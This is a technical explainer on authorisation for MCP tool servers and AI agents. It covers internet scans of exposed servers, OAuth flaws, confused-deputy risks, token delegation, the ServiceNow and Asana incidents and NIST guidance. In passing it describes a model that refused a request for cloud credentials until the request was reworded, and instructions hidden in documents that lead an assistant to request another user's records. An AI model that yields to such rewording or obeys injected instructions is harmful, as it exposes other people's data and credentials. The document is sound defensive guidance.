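Every revision of MCP since March 2025 has required a client using HTTP to send its token with each request, even within a session. Until July 2026, the server could issue a session ID after an opening handshake, and the client would repeat that ID in later requests. A developer might break the rule by verifying the token once and then treating the session ID as proof of identity. MCP removed sessions in July 2026, so there is no longer a session ID to misuse, and each copy of a server has to verify the token on the requests that reach it.

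Old clients will remain in use for some time. A server that supports only the new revision should ignore any session ID it receives. A server that also supports earlier revisions may still issue session IDs, so reviewers need to test both kinds of request. Support for the older kind could easily be forgotten, as the company's chat API was.

When a server keeps data between calls under a handle, the MCP project's guidance suggests combining the handle with the user ID from the verified token to form the storage key. If Ben then sends Ana's handle, the server looks under Ben's ID and finds nothing.

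The November 2025 revision included an experimental feature for long-running tasks that let a client list those tasks. When the project moved the feature into an extension in July 2026, it dropped the list operation because listing could not be "scoped safely without sessions".

### Headers that must agree with the body

Since the July 2026 revision, the tool's name appears in a request's header as well as its body, so the two names can differ. Suppose the gateway lets Ana use the tool that reads leave records but not the one that edits them. If the header names the reading tool and the body names the editing tool, the gateway, which checks the header, would allow the request, and the tool server, which acts on the body, would make the edit.

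The tool server must compare the two and reject the request with status 400 if they don't match. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the body as the source of truth.

A server can also mark some of a tool's arguments, such as a region or a record number, to be copied into headers, so a gateway can read them as well as the tool's name. The gateway would still need to know whose record it was to make an object-level check.

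Older revisions do not require servers to compare the headers with the body, so a caller could claim to use an old revision and send a header that the tool server never checks. The specification recommends that a gateway that enforces policy on headers reject requests that give an older version or no version. Following this advice will block older clients, and an operator who doesn't follow it should have the gateway read the body.

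### Cached lists and documents

Servers now specify how long a client may keep lists of tools and some other results, and who may share them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), any client or gateway may store a "public" result and give it to any user, even if the original request needed a token. A "private" result may be reused only within the same authorisation context, so requests with different access tokens need separate caches.

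Suppose the leave server gives administrators a longer list of tools than other employees, but its developer marks the lists as public. An administrator signs in first, and the gateway stores the administrator's list and later gives it to Ana. She learns the names of the administrative tools, and her assistant may try to call them. The server can still refuse if it checks her permissions on every call.

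The same mistake is more serious for documents, which MCP servers can offer as "resources". If the server marks Ben's salary letter as public, a gateway that has stored the letter may send it to anyone who requests the same address. If Ana requested it, the gateway could reply with its stored copy without contacting the server, so the server's access check could not stop the disclosure.

A developer can avoid both mistakes by keeping the default cache settings in the official Python software development kit. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that, by default, the kit marks every result as private and gives it a lifetime of zero. A developer therefore has to add a public label deliberately, and a reviewer can search the code for it.

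## What scans of live tool servers found

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets operators decide whether a remote tool server requires a login. A study of live servers published in May 2026 found that about four in ten offered their tools to anyone. It also tested some of the servers with a login and found flaws in every one.

### How many servers have a login

The researchers behind the May 2026 study collected 28,715 candidate addresses through the device search engines FOFA and Shodan. They confirmed 7,973 of these as live remote MCP servers and sorted them by how they authenticate callers:

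- About 3,233 servers (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication.
- 2,428 servers (30.45%) used OAuth, the basis of MCP's own authorisation rules.
- About 2,312 servers (29%) used static tokens or keys.

These shares can be calculated because the total includes servers that require a login. A scanner can recognise such a server because a refusal that follows the specification includes the address of a metadata document. Several other scans counted only servers that answered without a login, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common logins are.

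Most of the 7,973 servers required either no credential or a static key, which works for anyone who holds it and so might not identify a person.

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. One exception was a customer-records server with more than 5,000 entries, now listed as CVE-2025-61510. The 40.55% is a share of servers, not of the data or users behind MCP.

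The researchers acknowledge that the search engines FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind content delivery networks, which large services use to handle traffic. Large services probably require a login more often than hobby projects do. If so, the true share of open servers on the internet is below 40.55%. Including servers on private networks could raise the figure, because operators often skip the login where they trust the network.

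### A reply, a list of tools and an executed call

An unidentified client that contacts a tool server may get a reply to its opening request, a list of the server's tools, or the result of calling one. Reports often call the server "exposed" in all three cases, but these are very different findings. A reply shows only that the server supports MCP. A list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. Only an executed call shows that the server will use its own authority for an unidentified client.

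A server can let clients list its tools without authentication but require authentication to use them. Google Cloud's *Manage MCP servers* says that clients can list the tools on Google's servers without authentication, while Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* tells users of one such server to set up authentication before using it. A scan that only requests the list would count a server like this as open. Google's list reveals little because Google publishes documentation for its tools. At Ana's company, an attacker who saw a tool for editing salaries on the list would know where to look next.

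Few researchers have called the tools that servers list, because calling someone else's tool can change data, cost the owner money or reveal private records. Wiz did call some. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the internet-reachable servers Wiz examined gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools. About 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server.

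If every server that returned data also listed its tools, about 60% of the servers with an open list returned data. The other 40% refused the call, failed or returned no real data. Treating an open list as proof of open access would therefore overstate the number of servers that serve strangers by about two-thirds. Even the 42% probably includes servers that are meant to be public.

Among the worst cases in Wiz's scan, one server returned a named person's retirement balance without a login, and another gave access to an internal tracker of security problems. Wiz also found tools for creating and deleting records but did not call them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A few servers passed requests to a language model with access to a command line, leaving the model as the only check. One such model refused a direct request for cloud credentials but complied when the request was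 reworded.

These servers typically store a credential for the system behind them and use it for every caller, which makes them confused deputies. This also hides abuse, because the database or tracker receives a correctly formed request from a known account and no failed login sets off an alert.

### A misleading 91.8%

In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla also tested how servers behave when called. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four scans during July 2026 and actively tested 414 of them. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth.

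Padilla's figure is the share of servers without OAuth. It includes servers that require a static key, although the discussion at one point calls the whole group "unauthenticated". The comparable figure in the May 2026 study is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with static tokens or keys.

Padilla's method explains much of the remaining difference. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it answered the opening request successfully, and excluded from the active tests any server that returned an authentication error. A server that followed the specification and refused the first request without a token would not have been tested, so the 91.8% describes a group that lacked many of the best-protected servers.

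In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) required no credential to call their tools. This share is a better guide to open access, but it probably still overstates the problem among all servers, for the same reason.

Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run system commands without authentication. This count comes from the tools' names and descriptions, which do not show that each tool works. Censys had earlier published the same number for services with system-control tools, in a pool about 20 times as large. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

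### Servers that are open on purpose

Some servers in these counts have no login because they don't need one. Bitsight, a company that measures cyber risk, found open servers that simply let AI applications read a product's public documentation. These servers give everyone the same answers, so they don't need to check who is asking. Wiz also says that many servers allow anonymous access by design, and that the risk depends on what a server can do and what it connects to.

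The operator of a public server should still run it under an account that can read only public data. If a documentation server's account can also read internal drafts, a tool that takes a document's address from the caller may return one of them. The operator also needs to limit each caller's usage, since strangers can run up the bill.

Padilla recommends that software kits for building MCP servers require OAuth on network connections unless a developer explicitly turns it off, so that going without it is a deliberate choice.

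### What each scan counted

Published totals for exposed MCP servers range from several hundred to more than 21,000. As with the Ollama scans, the totals depend mostly on where each team looked and what it counted as a server.

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how the security company Knostic used more than 100 Shodan filters to find 1,862 servers. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, without calling any tools, and all of them listed their tools without a login. This 100% is not directly comparable with the 40.55%, because Knostic built its map from servers that responded to an unauthenticated opening request. Servers that demanded a login at that point had little chance of entering the sample.

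Bitsight's total was lower because its criteria were stricter. Cruz explains in *It's 2 AM* that Bitsight selected web addresses with signs of MCP, such as "mcp" in the host name, and tried three common paths on each. It counted a server only if it completed the opening exchange and listed its tools without authorisation. Roughly 1,000 servers did so. Bitsight also found more than 1,100 apparent honeypots that gave the first sign of an MCP server. The ones it sampled never completed a connection and had hundreds of other ports open. Including the apparent honeypots could have more than doubled the total.

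Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 8,758 network addresses as of 28 April 2026. Of those services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. One machine or organisation can run many services, and a single address hosted 177. Censys had found more than 21,000 services by 6 May, but it had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so most of the increase after 28 April probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed.

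Censys read the servers' tool lists but did not call any tools, and it warns that a tool whose name suggests it runs commands may do nothing. It also argues that its scanner could not have read the lists if the operators had implemented OAuth properly. Google's servers are a counterexample because they publish their tool lists but require a login to call the tools.

Duplicates can also inflate a total. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports that the firm found 2,305 open servers in June 2026 but cut the count to 2,045 after discovering that some address ranges gave the same response at every address. One server name, "news-extractor", appeared 260 times, almost always on one company's network. Censys lists 262 services with that name in its own data.

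| Scan | What the total includes | Total | Listed tools without a login | Did the team call tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg (Knostic) | Servers found with Shodan filters | 1,862 | All 119 checked | No |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | Servers that listed their tools to a stranger | About 1,000 | All, by definition | No |
| Censys, April 2026 | Services that answered an opening request | 12,520 | 11,379 with at least one tool | No |
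| May 2026 study | Live servers, with or without a login | 7,973 | 40.55% | Not at scale |
| GuidePoint Security, June 2026 | Open servers, without duplicates | 2,045 | No separate figure | No |
| Wiz | Internet-reachable servers in cloud environments | Not given | About 70% | Yes, and 42% returned real data |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Servers that answered an opening request | 640 | No separate figure | Yes, on 414 servers |

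Comparing different teams' totals can't show growth, so a repeated count by the same team is a better sign. The security company TrendAI reported in *MCP Security* that it had found 492 servers without client authentication or encryption, and its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports that the number had almost tripled.

Totals also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were probably temporary copies that developers had started for a test. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical had disappeared. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, and it may return at another address with the same fault.

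### Are the open servers simply old?

Wiz and Censys differ on how common the original MCP version from November 2024, which had no authentication, still is. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found use it, which suggests they are exposed because they were built before MCP included authentication and their operators never updated them. Censys found it on only 8.3% of services, and found the March 2025 version, which included OAuth, on 89.4%.

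Both results can be accurate, because client and server negotiate the version when they connect. A server that supports several versions may accept whichever one the scanner proposes. Censys calls the March 2025 version current, although two later versions already existed, so its scanner probably proposed that one. Wiz's may have proposed the older one. If so, neither figure shows how old the servers are. Updating them would not necessarily add a login, since authorisation is optional in the newer versions too.

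### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

The May 2026 study also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a sample unrelated to Knostic's 119. It reported 325 confirmed flaws, with at least one on every server, and 39 servers had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories.

Each category concerns a binding, which is a link that the servers are supposed to maintain between two parts of the sign-in. If a binding breaks, the authorisation server may do every step correctly for Ana and still deliver the result to somebody else.

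| Category | Link that breaks | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | An application's identity and the address that receives its codes | 115 (96.6%) |
| Open client environment | The program that starts a sign-in, the program that finishes it, and what the user approved | 102 (85.7%) |
| Delegated authorisation | The sign-in to the tool server and a second sign-in to a service behind it | 18 (15.1%) |
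| Common OAuth mistakes | A sign-in request, its reply and the single use of its code | 34 (28.6%) |

A client that registers dynamically supplies its own return address for the temporary code. On 114 servers, anyone could register any return address, so an attacker could get a genuine client ID and have its codes sent to an address they control. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker's client both starts and finishes the sign-in. Twelve servers also accepted client IDs that nobody had registered.

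It is debatable how far the open registration is the operators' mistake. The specification recommended dynamic registration until November 2025, and an authorisation server that accepts unknown applications cannot have a complete list of their return addresses in advance. The researchers suggest limiting the permitted addresses or moving to client metadata documents.

The open client category arises because MCP clients usually run on the user's machine, where they cannot keep a long-term secret. They depend instead on PKCE and on the user checking the consent page. But 81 servers accepted a sign-in without PKCE or with a weak form that does not hash the secret, and 72 did not show the user where the authorisation code would go.

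Delegated authorisation adds a second sign-in. If Ana connects her assistant to a tool server for a document service, she may sign in to the tool server, which then sends her to the document service to grant access to her account. Of the 119 servers, 81 worked this way. Twelve used PKCE for the first sign-in but not the second. Seven put the address for the final step into data that passed through the browser, and did not check whether someone had altered it.

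The remaining flaws are already known from other websites. On 28 servers, the authorisation server did not strictly compare the return address in a request with the registered one, and 15 of those accepted an entirely different domain. Six let a client use the same code twice. Three did not properly use the "state" value, a random string that lets a client recognise the reply to its own request.

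### How the detector found them

The researchers built their detector as an add-on to Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web traffic, and used the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code as the MCP client. An existing add-on, OAuthScan, could already find common OAuth mistakes, but it could not tell the two sign-ins of a delegated connection apart. The new detector works in four stages:

1. It picks the sign-in messages out of the traffic and looks at where each reply is going. A return address on the user's machine belongs to the first sign-in, and one on a remote tool server belongs to the second.
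2. It joins the messages of each sign-in together. The state value links a request to its reply, and the temporary code links the reply to the exchange for a token.
3. It checks the recorded messages for missing or inconsistent protections, such as PKCE on only one of the two sign-ins.
4. It sends slightly altered requests to see whether the server refuses them. A person inspects the consent page, because only the page itself shows what a user would see.

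The detector raised 379 alerts. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 325, a precision of 85.75%. The results include only these confirmed flaws, not the 54 false alarms.

The detector was much less reliable for some flaw types than for others, so the average is a poor guide for a security team that wants to reuse it. It raised no false alarms about open registration. For unregistered client IDs, it raised 18 false alarms and found 12 confirmed flaws, so most of these alerts were wrong. For mismatched return addresses, it raised 25 false alarms and found 28 confirmed flaws. When testing for these last two flaws, the detector followed at most five redirects and could miss a check that came later.

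The reported recall, the share of real flaws that the detector caught, is 99.69% because the reviewers found only one flaw that the detector had missed. The calculation leaves out any flaws that both the detector and the reviewers missed. The published server counts for the nine flaw types also add up to 335 rather than 325, but this inconsistency is too small to change the overall picture.

### From 119 servers to the rest

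The 119 servers are 4.9% of the 2,428 that used OAuth, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Each server had to support dynamic registration and let the testers sign in with their own accounts. The sign-in requirement probably excluded most servers that only a company's employees can use. The registration requirement excluded servers that accept only applications arranged in advance, which cannot have the open registration flaw.

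The 96.6% rate of registration flaws is therefore good evidence about servers that let unknown applications register and members of the public sign in, but not about OAuth servers as a whole. The study also found 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised an address for dynamic registration, so the feature is common. Finding out whether each of those servers restricts return addresses would require testing it.

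Ordinary OAuth providers have such failings too. The testing tool OAuch examined 100 of them and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Skipping or weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the servers in the MCP study. The samples differ too much to show that MCP servers are worse, but they do show that it is normal to find at least one flaw on nearly every OAuth server.

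### Why many of the flaws need a deceived user

These flaws are harder to exploit than a missing login. To exploit open registration, an attacker has to get Ana to follow a link, sign in and approve the request. A missing PKCE check matters only if the attacker can also get the code, for instance through a mismatched return address. The researchers confirmed that the checks were missing, but did not take over real users' accounts.

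The consent page is therefore an important defence. Of the 119 servers, 114 had open registration and 72 did not show the return address, so at least 67 had both flaws. On those servers, Ana could read the consent page carefully and still not learn that the code would go to a stranger. The researchers showed in controlled tests that such combinations can let an attacker take over an account, and seven of the nine CVE numbers they obtained concern open registration.

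An attacker who deceives Ana can reach whatever she can reach through that server, but must deceive Ben separately to reach his data. If a server is open and stores a powerful credential, an attacker may reach everyone's data at once without deceiving anyone. An operator who finds a registration flaw should keep the login running while fixing it.

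## Carrying the user's own permissions through the agent to the data

A tool server that requires a login can still use one powerful credential for everyone who signs in. This is the quickest way to build an assistant. The company creates a service account that can read every leave record, puts its key in the tool server's settings, and uses that key for requests from Ana, Ben and everybody else. Each of them can reach anything the account can reach, limited only by which calls the model outputs.

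Red Hat considers giving an agent a single high-privilege credential one of the most dangerous patterns in AI systems. Such a credential also hides abuse, as it does on the open tool servers that Wiz examined.

As a shortcut, some users give the agent their own password or key. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says this has quickly become common. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the logs do not show which of them acted.

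### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

A Tymshare customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

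Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Its code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Making the compiler check file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

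Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. A capability identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

In the company's assistant, the tool server takes the compiler's role. The service account supplies the authority, and a record number in the tool call replaces the file name. Ana can obtain Ben's record if the server uses the account's permission to fetch the record number in her call. She may not have intended this, since the number could have come from a mistake by the model or an instruction hidden in a document.

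The compiler needed its own authority to write to the statistics file, which users were not supposed to edit. A tool server likewise needs to write an audit log that Ana cannot change. It can keep an account for this, as long as it never uses that account to fetch records for her.

### The intersection rule

A call made for a user should have only the authority that the user, the agent and the task have in common:

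*authority of the call = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Zhou and Zhang similarly define the grant for a task as part of the user's authority, within limits set by the organisation's policy. The user and the agent may each have permissions that the other lacks. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may request something that the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

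Suppose Ben asks the assistant to summarise all current job applications. The company does not let the assistant open outside websites, and only directors may read applications for the finance director post.

| Call | Ben may do it | The agent may do it | The task covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application for a sales post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read an application for finance director | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
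| Open a website linked in an application | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read Ana's leave record | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

With a shared service account, the server checks only the agent's permissions, so Ben's assistant can read the finance director applications. If the assistant uses Ben's own login, the server checks only his permissions, so the assistant can open the website. An instruction hidden in an application could make the assistant request Ana's leave record, and both shortcuts would allow the request.

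The task's permissions are the hardest to define, because users describe tasks in ordinary language and the agent may discover what it needs only as it works. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents in one repository. The agent may need to read one dataset, but it should not be allowed to edit records or search other systems just because that would be convenient. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which 63% of organisations could not enforce such limits on agents.

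A language model can suggest the task's permissions with little risk, because its suggestion can only narrow what the other two sets allow. If the agent needs more access partway through, it can ask Ben, but NIST warns that people who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

Some agents are started by a schedule or an event and have no user. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes these from agents that act for a person and must be limited by that person's permissions. For example, a nightly program that reminds managers about unused leave should have its own account with narrow permissions. If it saves a report on all employees, the server has to check Ana's permissions when she later asks the assistant about that report.

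The rule also applies to each call separately. Ben may read any leave record, so an agent with a suitable task could copy all of them without making a forbidden call. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unresolved problems in agent authorisation. Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, addresses it by recording the session's history and budgets and refusing prohibited combinations of actions.

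### Four ways to convey the user's identity

To apply Ana's permissions, the personnel system has to identify her as the user making the request. The tool server can pass on her identity in four main ways.

| Method | Who could name the wrong user | What a thief could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key and a user name | Anyone who holds the key | Every user's data |
| Ana's token, forwarded | Only someone who can sign tokens | Whatever the token permits, at every service that accepts it |
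| Exchanged token | Only someone who can sign tokens | One service, within the new token's scopes |
| Signed delegation chain | Only someone who holds the signing keys | Whatever remains after every restriction in the chain |

With a shared key, the data service has to trust the user name that the calling program sends. This can work if one well-protected gateway holds the key and always takes the name from a verified session. Even then, a single mistake in the gateway can expose everyone's records.

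MCP forbids forwarding Ana's token, even though it proves that she signed in, because each token should name the one server that may accept it.

Token exchange, which the OAuth standard RFC 8693 defines, solves this problem in four steps:

1. The tool server verifies the token that came with Ana's request.
2. It sends that token to the authorisation server, normally proves its own identity, and asks for a new token for the personnel system with one scope, such as reading leave records.
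3. The authorisation server decides whether this tool server may act for Ana there, and issues a short-lived token.
4. The personnel system verifies the new token and checks whether Ana may read the requested record.

The new token can be used for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only Ana, so the personnel system cannot detect that a program is acting for her. A delegation token also names the tool server in a separate field. Delegation suits the intersection rule better because the personnel system can check both sets of permissions and record both names.

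Under RFC 8693, the authorisation server decides how broad the new token is, and the standard does not guarantee that it is narrower than the old one. If the server gives the tool server broad scopes for every user, the company has nearly recreated the service account. The standard also lets a token record a series of programs that acted in turn, but the earlier ones are for information only, and the receiving service bases its decision on the user and the most recent program. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, which uses token exchange for enterprise agents, adds that the mechanics change when delegation crosses an organisational boundary.

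A signed delegation chain can enforce the limits from every step. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems, including CAPMAS, which uses a kind of token called a Macaroon. The service that issues a Macaroon has a secret key *k* and calculates a signature with HMAC, a keyed function that is infeasible to reverse:

*s₀ = HMAC(k, token ID)*

Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction and calculate a new signature from the old one:

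*s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)*

Suppose Ana's assistant adds "leave records only" and passes the token to a second agent with *s₁* but not *s₀*. The second agent can add "until 10:05" and calculate *s₂* from *s₁*. It cannot remove "leave records only", because it would need *s₀* to produce a valid signature without that restriction. The issuing service has *k*, so it can recalculate the whole chain and apply every restriction.

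The mathematics stops an agent from widening its authority, but sensible restrictions still have to be chosen, and in some of the systems Zhou and Zhang describe, a model may choose them. A thief can use a stolen Macaroon within its remaining limits. To protect against the use of stolen tokens in general, NIST recommends methods such as DPoP, which also require the sender to prove that it holds a private key.

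Token exchange is probably enough for Ana's employer, which runs its own sign-in service. A delegation chain is more useful when several agents pass work to one another. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the authorisation context through a series of services and help narrow authority at each step.

### ServiceNow's shared secret and email addresses

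A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for support tickets and staff requests, shows the risk of relying on a shared key and a user name. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) says the flaw let an unauthenticated user impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. The record rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

ServiceNow lets outside chat programs send messages to its assistant. The chat program authenticates with a static secret, and ServiceNow then links the person writing to a ServiceNow account. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found two faults in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The connections came with the same secret for every customer, and they linked a person to an account by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator, even if the customer required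 single sign-on and a second factor.

AppOmni considers the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, because an attacker could send messages as someone else but could not receive the replies. The risk grew because a message could also start an AI agent. ServiceNow gave customers an example agent that could create records in any table, and Costello used it to create an administrator account.

ServiceNow applied the permissions of the wrong user, and the agent's own permissions were too broad to limit the damage. If ServiceNow had barred the example agent from the tables for accounts and roles, it could not have created an administrator account at anyone's request, even a real administrator's.

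AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company updated most of the instances it hosts and gave the patches to customers who run their own. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. The Hacker News found no evidence of attacks, and a CISA assessment on 14 January 2026 listed none.

AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when linking accounts, approving agents before use and removing unused ones. It also calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far, but it sells security for cloud software and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

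### Identifiers that the model fills in

An attacker supplied the email address in the ServiceNow case, but in an ordinary tool call the model supplies the identifiers. It may copy a customer number from the wrong document or output one that appears nowhere in its context. If a company numbers its 5,000 employees from 1 to 5,000, almost any wrong employee number the model outputs will belong to another employee.

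The simplest protection is to remove the argument that identifies the user. A tool that returns the caller's own leave balance does not need an employee number, because the tool server can take Ana's identity from her verified token. The model then cannot use that tool to request anyone else's balance. Having the tool runtime fill in the number is weaker if the tool server accepts it without checking the token, because nothing then proves that the number belongs to the caller.

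Ben has to look up other people for his work, so his tool must accept an employee number. The number should only select the record. The server takes Ben's identity from the token and decides whether he may read that record. For conversations, the server can combine the number with the user ID from the token, as it does for handles.

Customer service is harder because people often give a customer number before they have signed in. The number identifies an account but doesn't prove that the account is theirs. A program outside the model has to verify the person, for example by sending a code to the telephone number on file, and store the result in the session. If the model makes this decision instead, a persuasive message may be enough to gain access to someone else's account.

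Two systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey add further checks. ToolFence checks where sensitive arguments came from, so it could stop a call for a leave record if the record's number came from a job application, even though Ben is allowed to read that record. ZTAC determines which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow the operation, then confirms that the operation reaches the same object.

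### Asana's exposure of data between customers

A server shared by many companies must limit every lookup to the right customer as well as the right user. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could have exposed one customer's data to MCP users at other customers. Lyons reports in The Register that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

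Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) cites Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed data may have included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. UpGuard (2025) reports that the incident did not result from an outside attack, and that the exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see. "The MCP user" here presumably means the user whose data was exposed, since people at other companies would not have had permission to see that data.

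TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks, which assumes that the bug existed from launch and that customers did receive each other's data. Asana said only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information.

According to Lyons, Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. It may have been a missing customer check, a shared cache or a mix-up between credentials. A server can guard against all three by taking the customer's identity from the verified token and using it in every database query, cache entry and choice of credential.

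### Searching only what the user may read

Document search needs the same limits, and applying them at the wrong moment can make it useless. Suppose the company's index holds 10,000 documents, of which Ana may read 40. She asks a question, the index returns the ten documents that match it best, and the application removes those she may not read. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the average number left is

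*10 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.04*

About 96% of such searches would leave no documents that Ana may read. To find ten, the application would have to go through about 2,440 results on average.

Permission and relevance are usually related, because people tend to ask about their own work. But even if Ana's documents were 50 times as likely to reach the top ten, only two would remain on average. Developers might then be tempted to give the model all ten documents and tell it not to reveal the ones she isn't allowed to see, which replaces a server check with an instruction.

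Removing documents afterwards can also disclose information. If Ana searches for planned redundancies and the page reports ten results, none of which she may open, she learns that such documents exist.

Filtering before the search avoids both problems. The search covers only Ana's 40 documents and returns the best ten. The index has to store each document's permissions with every passage taken from it, and the application has to supply Ana's identity from her verified session. Comparing a question with 40 documents takes little computing time. For larger collections, many indexes use approximate methods that avoid comparing every document, and a strict filter can make these methods miss good matches. Developers should therefore test the search with accounts that have narrow permissions as well as with an administrator's account.

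The permissions in the index are a copy and, like any stored permission decision, can go out of date. To catch outdated permissions, the application can check the ten results with the system that holds the original permissions before the model reads them.

A check at that point does not take back information that the assistant has already used. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can outlast the user's access to its source. If Ana's conversation history contains a summary of the project's documents, the company has to decide whether she may keep it.

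### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on guidance for several of these problems. In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when it acts on behalf of a person, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They also asked how to determine whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources.

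The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The paper limited the initial project to agents within organisations and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. It also excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents found by search, so the project may offer little direct help with permission-filtered search.

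The public could comment until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk description, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them for its August blog post, which advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. FedScoop reports that in the same month NIST outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development.

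Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, agents should have identities separate from those of the people they work for, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Preventing a confused-deputy attack requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. The principles also cover consumer agents, which the concept paper had left for later.

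NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations with commercially available technology, followed by a practice guide with example designs and build details. In November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.

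## Where to place the authorisation check

Once Ana's identity travels with her request, every component along the way can check what she may do. An enforcement point is where the system allows or refuses a request. The company's assistant could have one at the network boundary, the gateway, the agent runtime (the program that calls the model and executes its tool calls), the tool server or the data store.

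### What each enforcement point can see

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it misses | How a request can go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | The caller's address, the port and sometimes the calling program's certificate | The user, the tool and the record | Through any program that the network lets in |
| Gateway | The caller's token, the tool and, if it reads the body, the arguments | Who owns the record, and what led the model to make the call | By a direct connection to the server behind it |
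| Agent runtime | The task, the tool, the arguments and where they came from | The record's current owner and state | Through a built-in tool, another agent or a program that doesn't use this runtime |
| Tool server | The verified token, the tool, the arguments and usually the record | The task, and any text that influenced the call | By a direct connection to the database |
| Data store | The record itself and the account asking for it | The task, and also the user if the tool server doesn't pass on the identity | Through a copy of the data in a search index, cache or export |

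Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two ends of the table. A check close to the data is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and the reason for the request.

How much a gateway can check depends on how it parses a call. Uppala's proxy checks tool names but not arguments. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a layer that translates each call into a user, an action, a resource and the fields involved, and applies policy to those. The layer also filters results before they reach the model.

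Even a perfect gateway in front of the company's models and tools can't protect the prompt-editing route or the document index, because requests to them never pass through it. If the tool server also accepts direct connections, anyone on the office network with a working key could call it and bypass every rule in the gateway.

The tool server can prevent agents from bypassing these checks by refusing connections from anything but the gateway. In *Mandato* (2026), a gateway design for MCP, the tool servers accept a caller only if it proves with a certificate that it is the gateway, so an agent's attempt to connect directly fails immediately.

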